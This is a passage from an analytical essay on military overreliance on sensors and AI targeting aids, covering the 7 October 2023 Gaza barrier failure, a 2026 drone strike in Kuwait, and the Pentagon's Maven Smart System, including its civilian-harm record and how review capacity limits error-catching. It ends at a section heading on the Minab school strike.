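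This explanation fits Objective Peach, where some of the missing information may well have existed on another network. It works less well for Anaconda, because a faster link can't transmit the position of a fighter whom no sensor has found. It is weakest for Millennium Challenge, where the opposing commander chose his methods to defeat the sensors. More drones might have found his boats, but he would probably have changed his methods again.

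The two explanations also overlap. Tisserand credits the new technology with letting V Corps fight in 2003 with fewer forces, spread more widely and moving faster than had been possible before. This dispersion also put units beyond the range of their radios. Confidence in the network may therefore have helped create gaps in it, and a thinly spread force has fewer troops nearby when an undetected enemy appears.

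Orders written before a battle would help to distinguish overconfidence from poor coverage. A commander who knows he has little information about the enemy will usually keep a reserve, send out scouts and defend approaches where the map shows no enemy. Marcone covered the likely approaches to his bridge before the main attack came. Whatever he later thought of the small probes, he doesn't seem to have assumed that a map that showed American vehicles accurately also showed the enemy accurately.

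## Attacks the screens did not show: the Gaza border in 2023 and Port Shuaiba in 2026

Marcone put troops on the approaches to his bridge even where his map showed no enemy. The forces surprised on the Gaza border in October 2023 and at a Kuwaiti port in March 2026 were much more exposed than his when their warning systems failed. The failure in Israel was partly an omission error, in which people fail to act because the system flagged nothing, but superiors also discounted warning signs that their subordinates had seen. The Kuwait attack may also have involved an omission error, but it is still unclear why officers called soldiers out of their bunkers shortly before the strike.

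### The Gaza barrier

Israel's barrier ran above and below ground along its 64-kilometre border with Gaza and cost $1.1 billion. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas* lists radars, cameras, other sensors and remote-controlled weapons among the barrier's equipment. The weapons included machine guns in some towers. Soldiers known as observers worked in monitoring rooms at nearby bases, where each watched the camera feeds for one stretch of the fence. Most were young women on compulsory service. An observer who saw someone approach reported it, and a patrol went to look.

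This let a few soldiers watch a long border, but only while the cameras and their communications links worked. Hamas attacked the equipment with cheap drones, and DW reports that its fighters knocked out surveillance cameras and overpowered hundreds of soldiers. JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures* gives the Israeli military's figures. From 6.29 in the morning, about 5,500 attackers crossed the border through 114 breaches in the fence, by sea and by paraglider, under cover of 3,889 rockets and 57 drones. They overran the Nahal Oz base, which held one of the monitoring rooms, killing more than a dozen observers and taking seven hostage.

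Headquarters further back then lost track of their own side. The Gaza Division had a little more than 700 soldiers. Al Jazeera's *What Has The Report Into Israeli Military Failures On October 7 Said* reports that the planners coordinating the response didn't know for hours that the attackers had defeated the division. In Iraq in 2003, the map showed friendly forces more reliably than enemy forces because friendly vehicles reported their own positions. But to a distant headquarters, a unit that has stopped reporting because the enemy has overrun it can look much like one that has nothing new to report.

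### What the Israeli inquiries found

The military published the results of its inquiries in early 2025. According to Ynet, they found that the barrier had created a false sense of security, and that confidence in it had led the army to station fewer troops on the border. This is better evidence of overreliance than a survey of officers' confidence would be, because the belief affected where the army put its soldiers. When the sensors failed, there weren't enough soldiers at the border to fight without them, though stationing fewer would have been reasonable if the sensors gave enough warning to bring in more.

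The barrier seems to have worked against tunnels. The inquiries found that it forced Hamas to look for other ways to invade, and Hamas chose to go through and over the fence. The barrier may have been less capable above ground than commanders thought. The Jerusalem Post relays an Israeli television report that promises about technology were not kept, warnings were ignored, and the barrier had faults in its construction and readiness. The plans had included autonomous systems and robotics, but none of these findings attributes the surprise to a wrong judgement by software.

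Observers had also noticed suspicious activity for months. Survivors and relatives of the dead say observers reported fighters training near the fence and rehearsing raids, and that officers played down the reports. Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for such an attack more than a year earlier and called it Jericho Wall. According to JNS, the warning signs on the night before the attack included preparations for rocket fire, fighters entering tunnels and the activation of dozens of Israeli SIM cards inside Gaza. The offices of the prime minister and the defence minister received this information, but nobody woke either man.

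In November 2025 an expert panel that had reviewed the military's inquiries reported its own conclusions. According to the official summary, quoted in JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*, the surprise did not come from a lack of information, and direct intelligence "could and should have led to an alert". The attack is therefore a poor example of an omission error in the narrow sense, because people and systems had flagged a good deal.

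The military's prior beliefs probably explain much of its failure to expect the attack. According to Ynet, it assumed that Israel was much the stronger side, that Hamas was a secondary threat and that Military Intelligence "knew everything". All Israel News adds that Hamas had stayed out of smaller conflicts in 2022 and 2023, which reinforced the view that it didn't want a war. This was weak evidence, because Hamas would have stayed out whether it was afraid of Israel or saving its strength for a surprise attack.

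Someone who starts out sure enough of a belief can see a lot of contrary evidence and still hold it. Suppose one officer thinks the chance of a large attack tonight is 1 in 10,000 and another thinks it is 1 in 100. Both learn of a sign that is 50 times as likely on the eve of an attack as on an ordinary night. The first officer should now put the chance at about 1 in 200, and the second at about 1 in 3. If the first officer has made a mistake, it is in his starting estimate, which a better camera won't correct. Even a 1 in 200 chance might justify an alert, though, because a missed attack can kill more than a thousand people, while an alert deprives soldiers of a night's sleep.

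The belief that Military Intelligence knew everything also resembles trust in a complete picture. An officer who believed this could reason that a real attack would have produced a clear warning, and that without one the SIM cards probably meant nothing. It is hard to say how many officers reasoned this way. The panel judged only nine of the 25 inquiries thorough and reliable, according to Ynet. The nine included the inquiry into how the military planned to defend the border, but the panel considered the inquiry into the military's view of Hamas incomplete and the one into the night before the attack unfit to learn from.

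According to i24NEWS, the panel also noted that nobody had examined how the military handled intelligence in the preceding years, or the failures surrounding Jericho Wall. It praised the observers' conduct during the attack. The observers' complaint that their superiors ignored them fits the panel's other findings, but nobody had properly investigated it at that point.

### The strike on Port Shuaiba

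On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, an Iranian drone hit an American operations centre at Port Shuaiba, a commercial port in Kuwait. The drone killed six soldiers and wounded 35, according to ABC News' *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'* (2026). Most belonged to a reserve unit that coordinated supplies. The unit had moved there from Camp Arifjan, a large base nearby, because commanders wanted to spread out forces that Iran might target.

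The Associated Press (AP) and CBS News obtained the Army's report on the attack in December. It runs to nearly 400 pages, many of them redacted. ABC News' *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack* sets out the report's timeline. Alarms began at 10 p.m. on 28 February, and soldiers went in and out of bunkers overnight. A third alarm sent them back at 7 a.m. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), which carries AP's account, reports that a loudspeaker announced the all-clear at about 9.38 and the soldiers took off their helmets and other protective gear. The drone came through the roof just before 10 a.m. Survivors give slightly different times, with the all-clear at around 9.15 in CBS News' *Troops say Army ignored request for more medical support before deadly attack*.

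Radar didn't detect the drone, and no alarm sounded before it hit. Soldiers heard an unfamiliar noise for about 10 seconds, probably too little time for most of them to get back to a bunker. Anews' *Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the drone was a jet-powered Shahed, an Iranian attack drone, and dived vertically onto the building. A person familiar with the Army's findings told the Post that "none of the sensors picked it up". Hindustan Times' *US sensors failed to detect jet-powered Iranian drone that killed 6 servicemen* points out that jet-powered Shaheds are faster than the propeller-driven type that American troops in the region usually met.

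Military briefers told bereaved families that the drone was "undetectable" at the time. That claim seems too strong. Russia had already used similar drones in Ukraine, and the failure of the sensors near one port doesn't show that all sensors would have failed. Public accounts don't establish which sensors covered the port or how well they could detect a fast drone in a steep dive.

In January 2024, a drone that probably went undetected had already killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. The Washington Post's *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected* describes an initial assessment that the drone may have flown too low to be detected. Officials had rated the base a relatively low-threat site because 99% of attacks by Iran's allies had been in Iraq and Syria. ABC News reported that a later investigation found the Army's regional command had turned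 down a request for more air defences there. Patrick Frank, the general who led that command, was still in charge when the drone hit Port Shuaiba.

### What did the all-clear rest on?

News accounts of the Army's report don't explain why officers gave the all-clear. ABC News describes only the standard procedure, in which troops take cover when an alarm sounds and wait for an all-clear before leaving. AP interviewed 13 soldiers for *Soldiers and Gold Star families press Army leadership*, but their accounts didn't establish who made the decision. More than 50 pages of the report are completely blank, so the Army may know the answer.

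The all-clear may have referred only to missiles. The alarms that morning warned of incoming missiles, according to CBS News, and a ballistic missile passed overhead. If someone then confirmed that the missile threat was over, the all-clear could have been correct, but soldiers could have taken it to cover drones as well. The all-clear could also have followed a fixed waiting time or a message from another headquarters.

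Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who survived the strike, gives a different explanation. He told AP that Captain Cody Khork, who oversaw the unit's safety and died in the attack, thought the troops should stay in the bunker, but higher-ranking officers pushed him to get them cleared to leave. "No one knew the drone situation," Ramsbottom said. If that is right, at least some officers knew they lacked information about drones. They may have accepted the risk because they couldn't run a supply headquarters from a bunker. That could have been a bad decision, but they could have made it without anyone trusting a display.

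The command post had a screen, which showed missiles as the war began, but nobody has said publicly what it showed at 9.38. No public account from the Army, the survivors or the news organisations attributes the deaths to AI or to trust in a display. The case belongs here because soldiers left shelter while a threat that no sensor had detected was on its way, or soon would be.

### The dispute over protection

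The Army's investigators concluded that "every effort" was made to prevent deaths and recommended no disciplinary action. Many survivors disagree, and Ramsbottom filed a whistleblower complaint with Congress in November 2026. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism* reports his allegation that leaders received warnings about the weak fortifications and that the post had "no dedicated protection" against Iranian drones.

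| | The Army's report | Survivors and the whistleblower |
|---|---|---|
| Was the port a likely target? | Intelligence suggested that it wasn't, and planners thought its commercial role would deter Iran | Intelligence officers called it a likely secondary target, and some soldiers say it was on an Iranian target list |
| Did it have air defences? | All US sites in Kuwait had layered defences against missiles and drones | It had no counter-drone system, and the nearest Patriot was more than 16 kilometres away |
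| Was the building protected? | It had blast walls, bunkers and a loudspeaker alarm | The walls gave no protection from above, and the roof was tin |

Some of these claims are compatible, since Kuwait as a whole could have had layered defences that left the port poorly covered. The survivors are most convincing about what they could see for themselves, such as the roof, and sworn statements in the Army's own report largely support them. Their claims about intelligence are less consistent. Officers told AP that the port was not on the list of planned targets that American intelligence had obtained, but soldiers told CBS News they had seen intelligence placing it on a target list.

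They also disagree about whether anyone refused to send more equipment. Baldwin (2026), a US senator, quoted the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as claiming that "there was not a single drone or defense request denied at any level". But several soldiers swore that they had tried to obtain a counter-drone system before the strike, and one said the Army called it "not a priority" for the port. Hegseth's claim might be technically true if their requests never became formal ones.

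Some of those present defend the commanders. One enlisted soldier told AP that the criticism was unfair because the leaders had to weigh an essential mission against the usual risks of war. A wounded officer thought the port was a reasonable choice because it already had secure communications. Neither of the two generals who carried out the move had the power to change the site's air defences. But the investigation was meant to establish facts, not look for wrongdoing, according to an official cited in Arab News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses*, so the lack of disciplinary recommendations is weak evidence that nobody was at fault. Ramsbottom, who was deputy chief of operations and includes himself among those who failed, has asked for an outside investigation.

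As in Gaza, someone on site had reported a warning sign. At least five small quadcopter drones hovered over the port the night before the strike. Major Billy Key, an operations planner, reported them to senior officers and isn't aware that anyone acted on his report. Soldiers thought someone was using the drones to watch how they reacted to alarms, which would have shown where they went when the all-clear came. There is no public evidence that Iran used such observations to time the attack.

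### What a silent sensor is worth

As with the wood that might have hidden an enemy company, a silent sensor lowers the chance of a threat only as far as it would have detected one. A display that covers several kinds of threat can therefore be reassuring about one and nearly useless about another. Suppose an officer in a bunker thinks there is a 10% chance that a missile is coming, a 10% chance that a drone is coming and an 80% chance that neither is. His display then shows nothing. These numbers are invented, ignore false alarms and don't describe the sensors in Kuwait:

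| | Chance before | Chance that the sensors would miss it | Chance before × chance of silence | Chance after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | 10% | 5% | 0.005 | 0.6% |
| Drone | 10% | 80% | 0.08 | 9.0% |
| Neither | 80% | – | 0.80 | 90.4% |

The last column divides each product by the sum of the products, 0.885. Given the silence, a missile is almost ruled out, but the chance of a drone has hardly changed, and the combined chance of either is still nearly 10%. If the officer assumes that his sensors detect drones as well as they detect missiles, he will put the combined chance at about 1%. He might reasonably send people back to work at 1% but keep them in the bunker at 10%. The Gaza barrier could mislead in a similar way, because its success against tunnels was little evidence of how well it would stop an attack above ground.

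A good overall record doesn't show how well the sensors at one site work either. President Trump claimed that Iran had launched 8,000 to 9,000 attack drones and that only two got through and killed Americans. IBTimes UK's *Trump's Claims of Effective Defences Contrasted With Whistleblower's Account* explains that his percentage counts weapons that got through without killing any Americans as successes, so it isn't an interception rate. Many of the drones may also have flown towards places with better defences than Port Shuaiba. A soldier there needed to know how often the sensors covering the port would detect the kind of drone that might attack it.

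Adding sensors helps only if they miss different things. Suppose three radars each detect half of all drones. If their misses are independent, a drone has a 12.5% chance of escaping all three. If all three miss the same half, perhaps because those drones fly too low, the chance is 50%, and the second and third radars add nothing. Staff who then treat the lack of detections on three radars as three independent signs that no drone is there make the same mistake as counting one report three times.

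An all-clear also goes out of date. The port is about 104 kilometres from Iran, so a drone that flew straight there at more than about 310 kilometres an hour would still have been on the Iranian side of the border 20 minutes before impact. The drone's actual speed and route aren't public, but the all-clear could have been correct about the sky over Kuwait at 9.38 and still have put soldiers in danger by 10.

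A sensor that has stopped working provides no evidence against an attack, and its failure may be evidence of one. One camera can go dark for many harmless reasons. If 1 in 100 is out on a normal night and the faults are independent, the chance that five particular neighbouring cameras are all out is 1 in 10 billion. The real chance is much higher, because a power cut could disable all five at once. Even so, an officer who sees five cameras go dark together at dawn should assume that someone may be attacking the cameras until he finds out otherwise.

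## The Maven Smart System: how it works and how staffs use it

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in April 2017 to analyse drone video with AI. By 2026 every US combatant command was using the system, and it helped American forces choose targets in the war with Iran. It can offer staffs more possible targets than they have time to check, whereas the sensors on the Gaza border and at Port Shuaiba gave staffs too little warning.

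### From drone video to a shared map

In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who had just published a history of the project. Manson traces much of the project to Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel and intelligence officer who ran it day to day. In earlier wars, he had struggled to get regular information about roadside bombs from analogue records. He wanted AI to deliver intelligence straight to the officers running operations, bypassing the intelligence branch. That saves time, but it may also mean that fewer analysts question a report before someone acts on it.

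Google was an early partner in Maven, but left after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter opposing the work, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. Palantir, a data company, then built the map that users see, while Microsoft, Amazon and others, including the start-up Clarifai, supplied the AI that recognises objects.

The early algorithms often failed. Manson told Democracy Now! that Microsoft at one point gave up on finer categories and had its algorithm report only people and vehicles. The project had hoped to distinguish men, women and children. Practised analysts could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a basket of groceries, a difference of perhaps three pixels, but the algorithms couldn't. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that Manson's book puts the first models' detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain,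 and at times below 10%. The models have improved since, so these figures are a poor guide to today's accuracy.

Even a correct detection can lead to a bad decision. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Drawing on Manson's reporting, Shabibi (2026) writes in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat it as a threat.

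The system has since spread quickly. Manson put the number of accounts at more than 25,000 in March 2026. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) links to a September report that more than 100,000 personnel use it. The Marine Corps told its units at every level to give authorised staff their own accounts from 1 October. The Pentagon had already raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract to nearly $1.3 billion. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

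Replacing several systems with one means staff no longer have to copy positions from one screen to another, which takes time and introduces mistakes. But separate systems sometimes show conflicting information, which can alert an officer to an error that a single merged picture would hide.

### What the software does and what people approve

Manson describes the display as "Google Earth for war". Users see a map of white dots, each with details such as its coordinates, its elevation, what the object is and whether it is friendly or hostile. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, explained the steps behind it at a Palantir conference in March 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) summarises his account and adds what the language model does. The table simplifies these descriptions, which don't always specify which component does each job.

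| Step | Main technique | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Find objects in drone video and satellite images | Computer vision | Possible vehicles, people or equipment |
| Combine them with radar, intercepted signals and other sources | Data fusion | One map for the whole staff |
| List possible targets by type and order them by importance | Ranking, with a language model since late 2024 | A list with the most important targets at the top |
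| Match a target with a unit, a weapon and a direction of attack | Planning software | One or more courses of action |
| Read damage reports after a strike | Language model | A new target list, within minutes |

According to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, sources told the BBC that analysts' material went from Maven to language models, which helped identify potential targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors.

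People make decisions at several points. Officers plan some strikes long in advance, against what the military calls deliberate targets. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of these targets that analysts have compiled over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise the list, and reviewers check each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Albergotti's sources say AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, when there is much less time. They give AI a smaller role than Klare does. It isn't publicly known how many of the targets in Iran came from the old list and how many from Maven.

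For moving targets, the analyst who finds the target is rarely the commander who authorises the strike, so an analyst who accepts a suggestion is usually passing a candidate to someone else. But Stanley praised Maven for letting users go from identifying a target to "actioning" it in one system. If the commander looks at the same labelled dot on the same map, he makes a separate decision but may not check the facts independently.

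### Claude and its replacements

Until 2026, the language model in Maven was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. The Pentagon and Palantir say Claude is no longer part of the system, though they disagree with other sources about when it was removed.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to let the military use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, the defence secretary gave his department six months to stop using the company's products. American forces kept using Claude during the war. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" and that about 90% of classified work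 overall had moved.

According to TVN24's summary, the BBC's sources said that the department was still using Claude for analysis and intelligence only a week before it announced that it had stopped. They also described Claude as part of Maven, which suggests that it stayed there longer than Michael claimed, though both accounts could be true if the late use was elsewhere in the department. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a spokesperson has since confirmed that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". Michael was slightly less definite on 20 November. When asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic was still asking an appeals court to reconsider the ban that week, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To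 Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, says models from xAI, OpenAI and Google have replaced Anthropic's, along with Nvidia's Nemotron, whose trained parameters are public. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* also reports his claim that the change did not disrupt operations. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster.

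Neither man gave any figures on accuracy. As the Navy's display experiments showed, people can prefer a tool that makes them perform worse. Changing models also affects how well analysts' trust matches a model's reliability. An analyst who has used one model for a year may have learned that it confuses two kinds of radar, or that its output sounds equally certain whether the sources are good or bad. The next model will have different faults, and the analyst may trust it as much as the old one before he has had time to find them.

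### The case for Maven

Speed is the best-supported benefit. Central Command has told Manson that AI cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in March that AI tools helped leaders to "cut through the noise" and decide faster than the enemy could react. American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. Manson cautions that AI doesn't account for all of these strikes, since a large force with a target list compiled over decades could have hit many targets without it.

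Speed is most useful against moving targets. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States gave the Ukrainians "points of interest", which stopped just short of being targets because it didn't want to participate directly in the war. Manson heard that the Americans could find Russian mobile missile launchers far better than the Ukrainians could. In one case, Ukrainian forces hit what the Americans had identified as a launcher 18 minutes after learning of it. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour would have travelled 12 kilometres in that time, so a staff that took two hours would probably have missed it. Manson heard about this one success from people involved, who may be less likely to recount failures. But it shows why a commander might accept more mistakes for the sake of speed, particularly if a launcher is about to fire on a city.

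AI could also prevent errors. Computer vision can compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel, and other software can search public records far faster than an analyst. Albergotti argues that either might have revealed the school in Minab that an American missile hit in February 2026. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's first director, told him that future training would have to find the right balance between humans and machines.

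Palantir makes much larger claims. In March 2026 Sankar said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now done the work for twice as many targets in two weeks. By October he was saying instead that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now took one person four hours.

These versions differ a good deal. Six months of work by 50 people is 1,300 working weeks, while two weeks of work by 50 people is 100. The time he gives for the new method also fell about tenfold between March and October, from roughly a 40-hour week per 1,000 targets to four hours. He may have been describing different tasks, or Maven may have improved, but he is selling the product and hasn't published the data behind either version. Maven probably saves a lot of labour, but the size of the saving is unknown.

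None of these claims shows how often the targets were correct. A Palantir spokesperson told The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". That could be true if better information led to fewer mistaken strikes, but testing it requires comparing civilian deaths from strikes conducted with and without the system.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia

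The closest thing to such a test comes from Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm. American forces began using Maven's algorithms at an airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the Airwars version of the article in The Intercept. Airwars compared the strikes it attributed to the United States in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the figures, and the last row of the table is calculated from them.

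| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the greater number of strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from the rise in deaths per strike.

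The share of harmful strikes rose from about 9 of 64 (one in seven) to about 31 of 153 (one in five), but the rise could easily be chance. If the true rate had stayed the same, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in four. With so few strikes, it is hard to tell whether a typical strike became more dangerous.

Any of several other changes at about the same time could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes there. Commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

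The death counts are also disputed. US Africa Command maintained in early 2020 that more than a decade of strikes in Somalia had caused only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child in April 2018. But The Intercept (2020) found that the command's own internal documents listed seven reports of attacks that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019. Airwars's minimum counts are probably closer to the truth than the official count of two, though Airwars relies on reports from places that investigators can seldom visit.

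Shabibi fairly concludes that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. But his figures don't show that it increased harm, and he acknowledges that the Pentagon's secrecy about which strikes used AI makes Maven's role almost impossible to establish. The best test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that didn't, under the same rules. The months between the change of rules and Maven's arrival might also help separate the effect of the rules from that of Maven, although they would include few strikes.

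Maven could have increased total civilian deaths even if it reduced the average number per strike. For example, if civilian deaths per strike had fallen by a quarter while the number of strikes doubled, total civilian deaths would have risen by half. Whether that counts as a success depends on what the additional strikes achieved and whether commanders would have carried them out without Maven.

### More targets for the same reviewers

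Manson's figures suggest how the work of a targeting staff has changed. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports that more than 179 data feeds now go into Maven, and that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and about 5,000 afterwards.

Processing a target doesn't mean striking it. The 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war average about 340 a day, far below either figure. Staff or software must therefore be able to discard or postpone most candidates when the system runs at full capacity, and a mistaken target among the 5,000 can be dropped at several points before anyone fires a missile.

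Someone still has to check the candidate targets. If 25 officers each spend eight hours a day doing this, they have 12,000 minutes between them, which allows 12 minutes per target for 1,000 targets but only 2.4 minutes for 5,000. An officer with 12 minutes might open the original video, look at an older satellite photograph and telephone a colleague, but one with 2.4 minutes will probably have time for one of these at most.

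Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first but later came to trust it. He ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the system had flagged them. His story fits the laboratory finding that people check an aid less as they come to trust it. It doesn't prove automation bias, because he may have changed his mind after seeing that the suggestions were usually right, and Manson doesn't report how many were wrong. It is more worrying that he couldn't see the reasons for a suggestion, because he then had no good way to decide which suggestions to check more closely.

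An officer may also have personal reasons to follow the AI. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, writes for the Modern War Institute at West Point that a commander who trusts his own judgement and is wrong may look reckless, while one who followed the AI can claim to have used the best tool available. Hay also describes NASA experiments in which some flight crews used electronic checklists with automated cues. When the cues were wrong, these crews followed them more often than crews with paper checklists did, and talked to one another less before deciding. Less discussion would be a serious loss in an operations centre, where talking to colleagues is one of the main ways to catch a mistake. Hay accepts that nobody yet knows how strongly automation bias affects Army units in combat.

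Superiors can add to the pressure to use AI. One American official told Vincent that he won't see staff whose work hasn't been through AI at least once. He was talking about a general office tool, not Maven, and wanted people to learn a new skill. But a junior officer with a boss like this may find it easier to explain why he used a machine's answer than why he ignored it.

Two Israeli systems raise similar concerns. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, rapidly generates lists of targets with colour-coded estimates of the likely harm to civilians. Lavender also proposes targets. Reports that operators approved targets in 20 seconds are politically contested, and even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show what an operator was supposed to check in that time or whether anyone else reviewed the target. An operator may be able to confirm that a name matches a file in 20 seconds, but can't judge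 in that time whether the file is correct.

### What ranking leaves out

A commander can carefully review every option he is shown and still make a poor decision if software has already filtered out better ones. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), an Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command, argues that this problem is separate from automation bias. Talbert defines automation bias as giving a machine's recommendation too much weight when the alternatives are visible. In the triage trap, the commander can't see the alternatives and can only approve or reject what remains. On this view, teaching him to be more sceptical won't help much, because he has nothing to compare the recommendation with.

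Talbert describes an exercise in which he played on the enemy side. An AI system monitoring a hotel's cameras lost track of a man who left by a side exit in a simple disguise, with his head lowered. It moved that camera's feed below others where it had higher-confidence matches. When another sensor suggested that the man had gone, an analyst rewound the video and recognised his uneven walk. The system had worked as its designers intended, but an adversary had learned what it would treat as unimportant. Van Riper's motorcycle couriers exploited the American sensors of 2002 in much the same way.

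Talbert's distinction is useful but too sharp. Most researchers count omission errors as automation bias, and an analyst who ignores a camera because the software ranked it low is making one. The hotel video was also still available, which let the analyst find the man. Automation bias seems possible whenever a person could have looked further and had reason to. If the system deletes the alternatives or gives the commander no way to reach them, the commander has made no error of judgement, and whoever designed the process is at fault.

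Commanders have always depended on other people to narrow their choices. A staff that presents three plans to a general has usually discarded several others, but the general can ask what they were, and a good staff officer can explain why they were dropped. An officer who uses Maven may not know what the ranking formula left out, and the person who wrote the formula may work for a contractor thousands of kilometres away.

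Ranking can also push mistakes to the top of a list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system examines 1,000 buildings, of which 10 are enemy command posts. It recognises 9 of them, but also wrongly labels 1% of the other 990 buildings, about 10, as command posts. That is 11 mistakes in 1,000, an error rate of 1.1%. Command posts are important, so a list ranked by importance starts with the 19 buildings labelled as command posts, and 10 of those labels are wrong. A commander who was correctly told that the system was 99% accurate would be badly overconfident about the targets at the top of the list. Including the system's confidence scores in the ranking would help only if the 10 mistakes had lower scores than the 9 real command posts.

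### Why a second check may catch little

The number of wrong targets that get past a review depends on three things:

Errors passed = targets × error rate × share of errors that the review misses

The first column of the table below uses Manson's figures for Maven's daily capacity. The error rates and the quality of the review are invented.

| Targets a day | Error rate | Share missed | Errors passed |
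|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 20% | 10 |
| 5,000 | 5% | 20% | 50 |
| 5,000 | 2% | 20% | 20 |
| 5,000 | 2% | 50% | 50 |

In the third row the software is much more accurate, yet twice as many errors get through as in the first, because there are five times as many targets. In the last row the reviewers also have less time and miss half the errors. To keep the total at 10 with 5,000 targets and a 5% error rate, reviewers could miss only 4% of the errors, so they would have to do a much better job in a fifth of the time. These are errors at one stage, so the number of wrong strikes would be lower. A fair comparison would also include the valid targets that a slower staff would never have found.

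Adding a second reviewer works well if the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes. If each misses 20% of errors independently, only 4% get past both. But reviewers who use the same database will miss many of the same errors. Albergotti makes this point about deliberate targets, where reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt a target unless they compared current satellite photographs with older ones.

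Suppose 100 wrong targets reach a staff. Fifty come from misread images, and the other 50 come from outdated database records, such as one that still lists a clinic as a warehouse. The first reviewer compares each target with the database. He catches 40 of the 50 targets that came from misread images, but none that came from outdated records, because those targets match the database, so he misses 60 errors in total.

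| Second reviewer | Misread images left | Outdated records left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Uses the same database and is equally careful | 2 | 50 | 52 |
| Looks only for recent changes on the ground and finds half of them | 10 | 25 | 35 |

The second reviewer with the same database is just as careful as the first but removes only 8 of the 60 remaining errors, leaving 52. The staff might easily expect only 36 to remain, which would be true if the second reviewer also missed 60% of the errors he checked, independently of what the first had missed. The reviewer who looks for recent changes removes more errors than the second reviewer, even though he finds only half of the outdated records and none of the misread images.

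A language model that checks a target against the same outdated record will also find that everything matches, and it can do so 5,000 times a day. Like a copied report, its approval adds no new evidence about the building. A recent photograph, or a call to someone who has driven past the building that month, would do more to verify the target than a third signature.

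## The strike on the Minab school in February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US targeting database still listed the site as a naval base.

The Pentagon has investigated the strike but hasn't published its report, so most public information about the causes comes from unnamed officials. Some blame staff for relying too much on Maven, while others blame commanders for ignoring warnings that the intelligence was old.

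### The outdated record

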